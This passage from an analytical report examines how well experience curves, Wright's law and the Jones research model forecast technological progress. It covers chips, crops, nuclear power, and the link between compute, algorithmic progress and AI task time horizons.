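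Once efficiency stopped rising, the cost of fuel depended mainly on the price of coal, which has fluctuated for 130 years with no clear trend. Statistical tests couldn't distinguish it from a random walk, in which each year's price is last year's plus an unpredictable change. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik argue that this is normal for a traded commodity, because speculators would exploit any predictable decline. However cheap the plants become, their electricity can't cost less than the coal they burn, and that minimum changes with the price of coal.

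A floor on costs flattens the curve. Suppose a product costs $4, of which $2 is raw material at a constant price and $2 is manufacturing with a 20% learning rate. The first doubling of production cuts the total by 10%, and the second by about 9%. After ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in production, the product costs $2.21. Wright's law applied to the whole $4 would have predicted 43 cents.

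The floor is hard to see early on. If manufacturing had started at $98 and materials at $2, the first few doublings would have looked almost perfectly straight on logarithmic axes. A good fit to early data is therefore weak evidence of where the trend will stop, and a comparable ceiling on time horizons would be just as hard to spot in advance.

### Forgetting

Wright's law assumes that experience is permanent, so an aeroplane built ten years ago counts as much as one built last week, even if everyone who worked on the older one has left.

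Lanier Benkard tested this assumption in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), using Lockheed's records for the L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed delivered 41 in 1974 but eight in 1978, and the labour needed for each aircraft rose. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 40% of its accumulated experience every year, and staff turnover was a likely cause.

An imaginary factory builds 40 aircraft a year for five years, then eight a year for the next four. Under Wright's law with a 20% learning rate, the cost per aircraft falls by another 5% over those four years, because the total built rises from 200 to 232. If the factory keeps only 61% of its experience each year, its remaining experience drops from the equivalent of 94 aircraft to 31, and the cost per aircraft rises by about 43%.

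Forgetting is almost undetectable while production grows steadily, because remembered experience then grows at the same rate as total production and the usual curve fits well. If output merely levels off, new experience eventually only replaces what the company forgets, and costs stop falling. An industry could therefore match Wright's law through decades of growth and depart from it once growth ended.

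It isn't clear how common such forgetting is. Earlier research had found very rapid forgetting in the Liberty shipyards, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, obtained much lower rates from better records and concluded that the true rate may be zero. One difficulty is that yards changed the mix of ships they built, and starting on an unfamiliar vessel can look like forgetting how to build the old one. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found that allowing for forgetting across their wartime products improved the fit only slightly. Aircraft makers with large swings in orders may be more vulnerable to forgetting than most.

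### Costs that rise with experience

Van Doren reports in *Nuclear Power* that across 107 US plants from 1967 to 1978, costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity, equivalent to a learning rate below minus 100%. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined why costs rose in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*.

MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* reports that even when plants were based on an existing design, later ones tended to cost more than the first. Builders got less done with the same materials and labour. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase came from indirect costs, such as off-site engineering.

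People disagree about whether nuclear power's rising costs come from the technology itself or from conditions in the countries that built it. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* objects that the evidence for "negative learning" came almost entirely from the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that American costs rose because of policy choices, since other countries avoided a similar escalation. France does not fit either explanation neatly. Its costs rose despite a single state-owned utility and standardised designs, but there is some evidence of learning within individual reactor models.

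The policy explanation seems plausible, but even if it is correct, someone who applied a typical 20% learning rate to American reactors in 1967 would have been wrong by a factor of more than 2.5 after one doubling and more than six after two. To forecast accurately, they would have needed to predict the regulations and building practices as well as the number of reactors.

### When the product changes

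The price of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law well for nearly two decades, falling from about $850 to under $300. Ford then replaced it with better, more expensive cars, and the old curve did not predict their prices. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* uses the Model T to argue that extrapolation may hold only while a product has to meet the same performance criteria.

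Coal plants went through a similar change. Their construction cost per unit of capacity fell by about 80% between 1908 and 1970, then doubled by 1987, partly because new laws required plants to emit less pollution. Sulphur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%, and the extra complexity lengthened construction. These figures explain only part of the increase, and economists still don't fully understand the rest. But a plant with pollution controls is a different product from one without them, and comparing their costs directly makes the industry look as if it got worse at building plants.

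How much experience carries over to a new product varies. Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of memory chips, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that experience with one generation helped with the next in only two cases. The wartime results are a poor guide to how much carries over, because the military mostly ordered large runs of fixed designs. AI developers are more like the chipmakers, since they also move from one generation of product to the next.

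### Why a power law at all?

The power law fits many products, but this report has not yet explained why. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), by McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, derives the power law from trial and error. It builds on a 1986 model by John Muth, in which engineers search at random for cheaper methods and keep the best one they find.

In the newer model, a product consists of many components, and changing one of them also affects some of the others. A lighter engine, for instance, may need new mountings. At each step:

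1. Engineers pick a component at random and redesign it.
2. The component and those that depend on it, *d* components in all, get new random costs.
3. If the *d* components now cost less in total, the engineers keep the new design. Otherwise they go back to the old one.

In the simplest case, *d* is 1 and every cost between zero and some maximum is equally likely. If the component's current cost is 10% of the maximum, a random redesign has a 10% chance of beating it. At 5%, the chance is 5%. Each halving of cost therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, so cost falls as a power law of the number of attempts, with an exponent of 1.

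With three linked components, all three new costs have to be low together. Halving the total cost cuts the chance of a successful redesign to about an eighth (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2), so the next halving takes eight times as many attempts. In general, the chance of success is proportional to *C*^*d*, where *C* is the current cost, and the typical saving from a success is proportional to *C*. The expected fall per attempt is then proportional to *C*^(*d*+1). After *m* attempts this gives:

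*C* ∝ *m*^(−1/*d*)

So the exponent *b* is 1/*d*. It depends on how many components are tied together, not on the total number in the product.

| Linked components (*d*) | Learning rate per doubling of attempts | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times |
| 5 | 13% | 32 times |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times |

In real designs, some components have more connections than others. Engineers can improve a component by redesigning anything that affects it, and the best choice is the redesign that disturbs the fewest other parts. The component whose best redesign disturbs the most parts eventually dominates the cost, and its *d* sets the long-run exponent. A more modular design, with fewer connections between parts, should therefore improve faster.

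The model sensibly explains why learning rates differ, but it is hard to test. If cheap designs are rarer or more common than the simplest case assumes, the exponent becomes 1/(γ*d*), where γ measures how rare they are. Nobody can observe γ directly, so a learning rate of 21% could mean three linked components with γ = 1, or six with γ = 0.5. The derivation also assumes that costs can get arbitrarily close to zero, but if costs have a floor, successful redesigns eventually run out.

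The model's horizontal axis is also cumulative attempts at improvement, rather than Wright's cumulative production, so it gives Wright's law only if attempts rise in proportion to production. On this view, cumulative production is a stand-in for cumulative research effort, and a company that doubled its engineering staff while making the same number of products would move along the curve faster.

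### A power law that comes from averaging

In psychological studies of practice, the time people take on tasks such as rolling cigars or reading upside-down text also seems to fall as a power of the number of attempts. Practice is clearly the cause here, because the experimenter decides how much each person practises.

The shape of the learning curve is less certain. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued that the power law came largely from averaging many people's results before fitting a curve, as earlier researchers had often done. Heathcote and his colleagues found that an exponential curve usually fitted individuals' results better, meaning that each attempt removed a constant percentage of the remaining avoidable time.

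Suppose two workers each waste ten minutes on a task, and one halves the waste every week while the other cuts it by 10% a week. Their average waste falls by 30% in the first week, from ten minutes to seven. In the sixth week it falls by only 12%, because the slow learner now accounts for nearly all of the remaining waste. The average falls by a smaller percentage each week, as it would under a power law, even though each worker keeps improving at a constant percentage rate.

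With enough people, the resemblance can become exact. If learning speeds *r* follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/*λ*, the average of e^(−*rm*) after *m* attempts is:

*λ* / (*λ* + *m*)

For large *m* this is a power law with an exponent of 1, even though no individual follows a power law. Other distributions of speeds give other exponents.

A factory's costs are also an average over many processes, so averaging could produce an industry's experience curve too. A forecast based on the curve could still hold, because buyers pay the average. But the exponent would then depend on the industry's mixture of fast and slow processes, and there would be no reason to expect the same exponent in another industry, or in the same industry after it replaced its slowest processes.

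### When extrapolation has been safe

Experience curves have worked best when production kept growing at about its old rate, because the forecast is then nearly the same whatever causes the improvement. If growth speeds up or slows down, the cause matters more, and the wartime data are a reason to attribute only part of the past improvement to experience.

The product also has to keep doing the same job to the same standard, and most of its cost has to be something engineers can still reduce. A forecaster can check both to some extent. Breaking a cost into its parts, as McNerney, Farmer and Trancik did for coal, shows which parts have stopped improving well before the total does. Regulation is harder to foresee, as the nuclear industry found.

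Trends for a whole technology have been more dependable than trends for one product. Singh and colleagues point out that individual components and product generations often follow an S-curve, improving quickly and then levelling off. The best performance available from any version tends to keep improving over longer periods, because new designs replace old ones. Its long-run path looks like an exponential with random shocks.

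Those long-run trends don't always seem to need exponentially growing effort, either. Singh and colleagues cite a comparison of patents and performance in which technologies kept improving exponentially even where patent counts did not grow exponentially. But patents are an imperfect measure of effort, because they count inventions and not the money or researchers each one required.

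## How much research has steady progress in chips and other fields needed?

Companies gain production experience as a by-product of making things to sell. Research is a separate expense, which economists measure by the number of researchers or the money spent on them. A chipmaker that wants better chips should make more of them if production causes the improvement, but hire more engineers if research does.

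AI developers, who release only a few models, are closer to the second case. Economists have a standard model of how research produces progress, and chips are its best-known test case.

### The Jones model

Growth models of the early 1990s assumed that a constant number of researchers would produce a constant percentage improvement every year. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the number of researchers had multiplied since the 1950s, yet growth had not sped up. He proposed a more general equation:

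dA/dt = *c* × *A*^(1−β) × *R*^λ

- *A* is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- *R* is research input, such as the number of researchers.
- λ sets how much extra progress comes from having more researchers at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times the progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.
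- β sets how much harder progress gets as technology improves. It has nothing to do with the β in METR's logistic curve or in Nordhaus's equations.
- *c* is a constant that makes the units match.

If β is 0, which was the older assumption, a fixed research team adds the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, such as a million transistors. If β is above 1, the absolute amount shrinks each year.

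Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

*g*_A = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. *R*^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research (*g*_R), and *A*^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives the steady state:

*g*_A = (λ/β) × *g*_R

If λ/β is 2 and research input grows 5% a year, technology grows 10% a year. Growth returns to this rate after a disturbance. When technology grows faster than this, *A*^β grows faster than *R*^λ and progress slows. The reverse happens when technology grows more slowly.

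So whenever β is above zero, constant exponential progress needs exponentially growing research. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, determines how fast research must grow. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, applies the same equation to AI software.

If λ is 1, the Jones model also leads to a form of Wright's law, with research in place of production, as in the trial-and-error model of design. Every researcher-year raises *A*^β by the same amount, so over a long enough period, technology is a power law of cumulative research, with an exponent of 1/β.

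### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with progress in several industries. They measured effort by dividing each year's research spending by researchers' wages, which gives the number of researchers the whole budget could have hired. A company that spends $500 million when researchers earn $100,000 has 5,000 of these "effective researchers", even if half the money goes to equipment. If its budget and wages both double, it still has 5,000.

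Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by the number of effective researchers. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year (compounded continuously). The research effort needed to sustain that growth rose more than 18-fold between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, or about 7% a year, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its starting level.

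The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold while chip research rose 18-fold, a figure people usually quote as a sign of how hard that research has become. Dividing the growth rate of transistors by that of research gives a λ/β of about 5. On this measure, chipmakers needed only about 14% more research for each doubling of the transistor count, and few other fields have needed nearly so little.

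Crops, for example, have needed far more research to keep improving steadily. New Things Under the Sun's *Micro and macro evidence on the productivity of R&D over time* reviews these results and notes that long-run progress is easier to measure for corn than for phones, because an ear of corn is much the same product as it was fifty years ago. Corn and soybean yields grew steadily while research on them rose 6-fold, counting work on pesticides and fertilisers, or more than 20-fold, counting only breeding and genetic engineering.

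Corn yields in Iowa a little more than doubled between 1963 and 2020. Comparing that doubling with the two research figures gives λ/β values of roughly 0.4 and 0.2. These are imprecise because the periods don't match exactly, but both are less than a tenth of the figure for chips.

Cotton and wheat fit the pattern less well. Both had long periods when research stayed roughly constant and yields kept growing at a constant rate. β may be close to zero for these crops, or farmers may have benefited from research on other crops, which the count for cotton or wheat would miss. Growth may instead have been slowing too gradually to notice. With the figures for corn, the Jones model implies that yield growth would take about 20 to 30 years to halve after research stopped growing, and yields vary from year to year with the weather.

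In medicine, too, constant research brought constant or even rising gains in some periods, mostly before 1990. Bloom and colleagues measured research on each disease by counting publications or clinical trials, and progress by years of life saved. Over the long run, however, each year of life saved took more research.

Machine learning appears to follow the same pattern. In a 2020 master's thesis, Besiroglu compared the number of researchers publishing on computer vision with progress on 56 benchmarks. The number of researchers had grown about tenfold, but progress hadn't sped up. Results for language processing were similar.

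### What the 18-fold figure leaves out

Some critics think Bloom and colleagues chose the wrong standard. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that it is odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. The first doubling of a chip's density adds an amount equal to the original density, but after 25 doublings, the next one adds about 32 million times that amount. On this view, it is hardly surprising that the later doubling takes 25 times as many researchers (the figure in an earlier draft of Bloom and colleagues' paper), and a little strange to call that a decline in productivity.

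The objection is right about the word "harder", but it doesn't change the forecast. With λ at 1, β for chips is about 0.2, so the number of transistors each researcher adds is proportional to *A*^0.8, which rises as chips improve. The percentage each researcher adds still falls, and a forecast of whether a doubling every two years will continue depends on that percentage. In corn, β comes out well above 1, so each researcher now adds fewer bushels as well as a smaller percentage.

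Some of the fall in productivity could reflect less able researchers, because an industry that hires 18 times as many people probably can't be as selective as it was. Dividing research spending by wages partly corrects for this, since a company that hires lower-paid researchers spends less and is counted as having fewer effective researchers. The correction fails where pay doesn't match ability. But for lower ability to explain the whole result, today's average chip researcher would have to be about an eighteenth as productive as one in 1971, which is hard to believe.

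Crowding could explain more of it. If λ is 0.5, an 18-fold increase in researchers amounts to only about a fourfold increase in useful effort, so much of the apparent exhaustion of ideas would come from researchers getting in each other's way. We can't tell from the data whether this is the case, because steady growth lets us estimate only the ratio of λ to β, though that ratio is enough to forecast steady growth.

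The case studies could also be unrepresentative. However, a review of the argument on the blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund that found the same decline outside the United States. Patent counts don't seem to show this decline. According to calculations in New Things Under the Sun, the number of US patents has roughly kept up with research effort and has recently grown faster.

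Companies have become more inclined to patent their inventions, though, and most patents are worth little. Kalyani (2022) classed about 15% of patents as "creative" because they contain at least twice the usual share of new technical phrases for their type of technology. Creative patents tend to accompany new products and faster productivity growth, while the rest generally don't. A raw count of patents is therefore poor evidence of how much innovation is happening.

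A harder problem is deciding what to count as an input. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors, Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) describes Rock's law, which holds that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. Taken literally, this is growth of about 19% a year. Some of that is inflation, but factory costs would still have risen much faster than research effort.

The number of transistors quadruples each time factory cost doubles, which is an elasticity of 2 with factory cost as the input. With research as the input, the elasticity is about 5. Neither figure isolates the effect of its input, because chipmakers increased both inputs together. Both figures are versions of Sahal's ratio, so outside progress inflates them, as Nordhaus showed for experience curves. University physics and better design software probably contributed to the growth in transistor numbers, which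 would put the returns to chip research below 5.

### What happens when research stops growing

The steady state describes where growth ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. If research input becomes flat, the Jones model gives a growth rate after *t* years of:

*g*(*t*) = *g*₀ / (1 + β*g*₀*t*)

Here *g*₀ is the old growth rate, and growth falls to half of it after 1/(β*g*₀) years. In the steady state, β*g*₀ equals λ*g*_R, so the time depends on how fast research had been growing. For chips, with λ = 1 and research growing about 7% a year, growth would halve in about 15 years.

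The table shows how long the number of transistors would take to double after a change in research growth. It assumes that research caused all of the progress and that no physical limit gets in the way.

| Growth of research input | Doubling time after 10 years | Doubling time after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 7% a year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Falls by half | 2.6 years | 3 years |
| Falls to zero | 3.3 years | 4.7 years |

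In *interesting point*, a forum comment on hardware trends, Todd suggests that steady gains in hardware efficiency need exponentially growing research, and that gains would drop to near zero if chip companies' research spending stopped growing. The first claim follows from the Jones model. The second is too pessimistic for the first couple of decades, at least on the numbers for chips, because a large research workforce that has stopped growing still does a lot of research every year.

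The slow response also makes the model hard to test. If research growth fell by half, the doubling time would be only about seven months longer after ten years. Over a short period, extending the past trend in a straight line, without considering research, would predict progress almost as well as the correct model.

### Does the calendar predict better than investment?

METR plotted time horizons against calendar time and extended the line. For the AI Futures model, Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues plotted them against effective compute instead, because they expected limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment to slow the growth of inputs at some point. They also wanted the model to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

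In a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, posted on 31 December 2025, a reader argued that a straight line in time should predict the trend better than a model that tries to follow changes in investment. The reader agreed that the trend would break if people stopped investing in AI altogether, or if AI sped up research enormously.

The reader cited the chip industry as evidence, and guessed that someone who used investment to forecast progress in chips in 1990 would have made bad predictions. The reader also made a plot with Anthropic's AI model Claude, in which Moore's law didn't fit well against the logarithm of the industry's revenue plus investment.

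In reply, a second participant cited the study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which Wright's law forecast slightly better than Moore's, as a reason to prefer Wright's law in a new field. The participant wasn't sure which cumulative quantity to use for AI. It could be the total hours that AI chips have run, or people's total use of the models, adjusted for quality.

A follow-up in the thread found that cumulative investment fitted notably better than current investment, although calendar year fitted slightly better still. Delaying the investment data by three years made no important difference. The data stopped at 2010, about when the original version of Moore's law ended. With later data, cumulative investment would probably have fitted best, but the commenter thought this was only because companies invested less once Moore's law was ending.

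The poor result for current investment is weak evidence against models based on inputs. In the Jones model, progress accumulates, so past research still counts and the cumulative total should fit better. Chip revenue is also cyclical. It fell by about a third in 2001, when the dot-com boom ended, but the number of transistors per chip did not fall.

Calendar years fit the data slightly better than cumulative investment did, but this is weak evidence. It comes from one quick plot of one industry, and both series rise smoothly for decades, so both were bound to fit well. The comparison also measured how closely each line matched past data, which is an easier test than the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues.

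Time might predict progress best for another reason, even if investment caused all of it. Conversable Economist describes Moore's law as a threat to chip companies, which had to keep up or fall behind. If companies treated a doubling every two years as a deadline and spent whatever it took to meet it, progress would follow the calendar closely. Spending would be a worse predictor than the date because it would be higher in years when the problems were harder, even though cutting it would have broken the trend.

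Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't bend the trend if a massive change would break it. This person was also surprised that each doubling of cumulative investment seemed to bring more progress in later years than in earlier ones, since technologies usually get harder to improve as they approach their limits.

One answer in the thread was that a lot of progress is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before it, however much money is available. Some things get harder and others get easier, and these effects usually cancel out unless one of them is very large. Better chips, for instance, make it easier to design the next ones because they run the software engineers use to do it.

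Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits with very short-wavelength light, is a good example of serial progress. According to a commenter, researchers demonstrated the basic optical method in 1986. Chipmakers started using it for mass production only in the late 2010s.

The serial argument explains why doubling the budget might not double the speed of progress (a λ below 1 in the Jones model), but it doesn't show that budgets have no effect. A moderate change in investment should change the trend, as the questioner said, but in chips the change would be too gradual to see clearly in a few years of data. The rising return to cumulative investment could also be an artefact of starting the running total with the first year of data, which exaggerates early growth in cumulative investment, as it does in cumulative production.

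Another commenter thought the comparison with chips was mistaken. Chipmaking is mass production, which Wright's law describes. The AI equivalent would compare the cost of producing a piece of text with the total amount of text AI companies have produced. Time horizons measure what a model can do, so this commenter thought they should depend on the scale of the model's inputs, such as effective compute.

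The reader who proposed the straight line also had doubts about the measure, and suggested that time horizons may be more like a chip's clock speed, the number of cycles it completes each second, than its number of transistors. Clock speeds also rose steadily for decades, but they largely stalled in the mid-2000s while the number of transistors kept growing.

The strongest practical argument for forecasting AI progress from calendar time is that time passes at a known rate. A model based on inputs can describe the mechanism correctly and still forecast badly because its inputs grow at an unexpected rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier forecast based on compute and research. It originally put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do) in 2040. Compute and algorithms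 then improved faster than expected. With newer data, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Extrapolating a straight line avoids that kind of error as long as inputs keep growing at about the rate they did while the trend was forming. If input growth slows, the faster inputs had been growing, the sooner the extrapolation fails. OpenAI's research compute doubled roughly every seven months, whereas chip research took about ten years to double. If compute is the main research input and λ is 1, the Jones model implies that algorithmic progress would fall to half its old rate about ten months after compute stopped growing, compared with 15 years for chips.

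## How is the link between compute and AI time horizons derived and fitted?

Whitfill and colleagues combine the growth trends in OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons with a model of how AI developers turn compute into better systems. They need this model because matching growth alone doesn't show that one trend depends on the other. In the model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's.

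Some of the assumptions behind this result are more secure than others. The most important is that compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits the pace of AI research.

### From compute to horizons

The derivation starts with a model's time horizon *H*, the compute used to train it *C*, and a number *A* for the quality of the developer's algorithms:

*H* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*A* × *C* is effective compute. *F* can be any smooth function, so at this stage the horizon could follow a power law, a logarithm or something else. But multiplying *A* by *C* means that an algorithm that doubles *A* must have exactly the same effect as doubling the compute, whether the model is small or large.

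This may not be true. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same performance at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements work this way, some of the progress credited to new algorithms comes from running old ones at a larger scale.

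The next equation is the Jones model, with experimental compute *E* as the research input:

dA/dt ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

This step makes compute a cause of algorithmic progress and leaves out researchers. Under this assumption, a developer that doubled its research staff without adding chips would make no faster progress. That could be roughly right if researchers already have far more ideas than they have the compute to test. Whitfill and colleagues say they chose the assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that it is contestable.

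The same assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. AI systems that do research count as labour, so adding more of them has no effect in this model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a contrasting example. Under one standard formula for combining labour and compute, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold with today's compute.

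The third step is calculus and adds no assumption. Because *F* depends only on the product of *A* and *C*, a 1% rise in either has the same effect on the horizon. Writing *g* for a growth rate gives:

*g*_H = γ × (*g*_C + *g*_A)

Here γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute when algorithms stay fixed.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that algorithmic progress has settled at its steady-state rate, which is λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. This is reasonable while compute is growing quickly. If λ is 1 and compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the gap between actual and steady-state progress halves in roughly seven months. If compute growth fell by half, the adjustment would take about twice as long. Developers would then go on benefiting from the earlier, faster growth for a year or more, which the formula ignores.

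They also assume that training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate as the total, *g*. The result is:

*g*_H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of more experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues show that the formula is also exact if experimental compute is λ/β times training compute. They consider this ratio plausible, but I don't think it fits the other numbers in their paper. Their λ/β of about 0.95 would mean a nearly even split between the two, but elsewhere they assume that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute goes to training. The result therefore depends on the two kinds of compute growing at similar rates. If training compute grew fourfold a year and experimental compute threefold, the formula would understate horizon growth by only about 10%.

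The last step uses the historical trends. If the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, and λ/β was also constant, then γ must have been constant. A constant elasticity makes *F* a power law over the historical range, but the derivation does not guarantee that the power law continues beyond it.

The trend in horizons has held fairly well over the full period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the set of tasks, combined new estimates with the original estimates for early models. The horizon still doubled every 196 days, although the points fit a straight line slightly less closely. If growth has sped up since 2024 without a matching change in compute, then γ or λ/β has changed, or the model is missing an input.

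Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth and multiplying the result by expected future compute growth. They don't estimate γ and λ/β separately. The forecasts therefore use Sahal's ratio, and the model is the reason for treating it as causal. As with experience curves, outside progress in algorithms would inflate the ratio.

The formula is also meant for changes in growth rates and is less useful for sudden cuts. The post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* criticises models that multiply today's algorithms by all the training compute a company has ever used, because a new algorithm can't improve a training run that finished years ago. In the post's simulations, cutting a company's research compute to a tenth and holding it there slows progress about sixfold compared with holding compute at its original level, with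 an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Whitfill and colleagues measure training compute differently, so the criticism applies less directly to them, but their formula has no term for a one-off cut.

### Why compare models from one family?

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* estimated the effect of compute by plotting METR's time horizons for well-known models against Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. The fitted elasticity was 0.694, meaning that ten times the compute was associated with a horizon about five times as long. The fitted line explained 73% of the variation (R² = 0.73).

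The post's title includes "kind of" because later models had better algorithms as well as more compute. Qwen2 72B, for example, had about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but a much longer horizon. The post's analysis couldn't separate the two effects, and in its data, release date predicted horizons better than compute did. A second fit, using only four GPT models, gave an elasticity of 0.509.

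Comparing models within a family avoids this problem. A developer often trains several sizes of a model with the same methods and releases them together, so compute varies widely within the family while algorithms and calendar time stay nearly the same. If the larger models have longer horizons, a trend over time can't be the reason. Experience-curve researchers rarely get such a comparison, because a factory builds its hundredth aeroplane long before its ten-thousandth, and its methods change in between.

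Whitfill and colleagues used two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which they chose because the training methods and data varied little with size. They had 30 data points, since most models had horizon estimates from more than one benchmark. They fitted this equation:

log *H* = a constant for each family and benchmark + γ × log *C*

The constants allow one family to do better than the other, or one benchmark to produce longer horizons, at every level of compute, but the slope γ has to be the same across families and benchmarks. If algorithms simply multiply compute, as the first equation assumes, better algorithms should raise a family's line without changing its slope.

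The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for the constants. The lines were fairly straight over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but they flattened at the high end, where extra compute brought smaller gains than the power law predicts.

Some of the flattening may come from how Meta trained its models. The Llama 3.1 models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and Meta trained all of them on the same text. The smallest was therefore trained on about 50 times as much text per parameter as the largest. Developers of leading models have probably kept this ratio more stable as they scaled up, so raw compute isn't a fair measure of the difference between the Llama models.

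To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the published Chinchilla loss formula, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training text. They calculated each model's error, then the least compute that could have achieved it with the best balance of parameters and text. With this adjusted measure, R² rose to 0.949. The elasticity was 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long when algorithms stay fixed.

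Another curve replaces log *C* with (*C*^ρ − 1)/ρ, so its elasticity can change with compute. If ρ is zero, this is the original power law. If ρ is negative, each further doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by a smaller percentage. The best fit had a negative ρ and an R² of 0.972.

An extra parameter always improves the fit, but this one nearly halved the unexplained variation. I'd treat that as a real hint of diminishing returns, though not strong evidence, because the 30 points aren't independent: several come from each of the same few models.

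In the scenario where OpenAI's compute growth slows, a one-week horizon arrives two years later than on the old trend under the power law, and seven years later under the flattening curve.

### How far can two families be trusted?

The test supports a constant γ but does not show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Every model in a family uses the same algorithms, so the data do not show how developers found them. Whitfill and colleagues also note that other theories could produce a constant γ. The assumption about research labour remains untested.

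Two families are also a small sample, and both date from 2024 and have similar designs, so their similar slopes are weak evidence that the slope stays the same when algorithms change a lot. Neither includes reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. In the comments on the 10x post, one reader pointed out that two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lay above a line drawn through the GPT models. Another expected the relationship between compute and capability to change once developers use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the original training.

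Most of the horizons in the test are also estimates from benchmark scores. METR ran the Llama models on its own tasks, but less carefully than usual, and Whitfill and colleagues advise giving those results less weight. The other horizons come from a method in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) for benchmarks with less detailed data. METR warns that the result from any single benchmark is fairly noisy.

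Converting scores to horizons can change the slope as well as add noise. Suppose every question on a benchmark takes a person an hour, and a larger model scores 80% and a smaller one scores 20%. With METR's logistic curve and a steepness of 1, their horizons are four hours and 15 minutes, a ratio of 16. With a steepness of 0.5, the horizons are 16 hours and just under four minutes, a ratio of 256. The scores and the compute are the same, but the estimated elasticity is twice as high. An analyst who has only an overall score must assume a steepness, so an error in that assumption would directly affect the estimate of γ.

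Scores close to random guessing are also a problem. Whitfill and colleagues dropped the smallest Qwen model from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, because even the next size up scored little better than chance.

### How fast have algorithms improved?

With an estimate of γ, the third equation can be turned around to give the rate of algorithmic progress:

*g*_A = *g*_H/γ − *g*_C

With an elasticity of 0.454, effective compute has to grow about 15-fold a year for time horizons to grow 3.4-fold a year, the rate in METR's original trend. If training compute grew a little over fourfold a year, better algorithms must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.5.

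Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year, meaning that developers need 3.5 times less compute each year to reach the same horizon. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, because the calculation divides by γ, which is small and uncertain. With a γ of 0.62 and the other figures unchanged, the estimate would be about 1.7-fold a year.

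Other estimates are just as uncertain and mostly higher. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold, and attributes much of the gain to better training data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold by tracking the smallest training run that reaches a given level of capability. Once one developer reaches that level, others can often match it with much less compute, for example by training on the first model's output. MIRI's figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast algorithms improve the leading models.

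### A worked example

Whitfill and colleagues don't calculate the combined exponent, γ × (1 + λ/β), from its parts, so the calculation here is ours. It requires a value for λ/β, the returns to research, for which they use 0.95 from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

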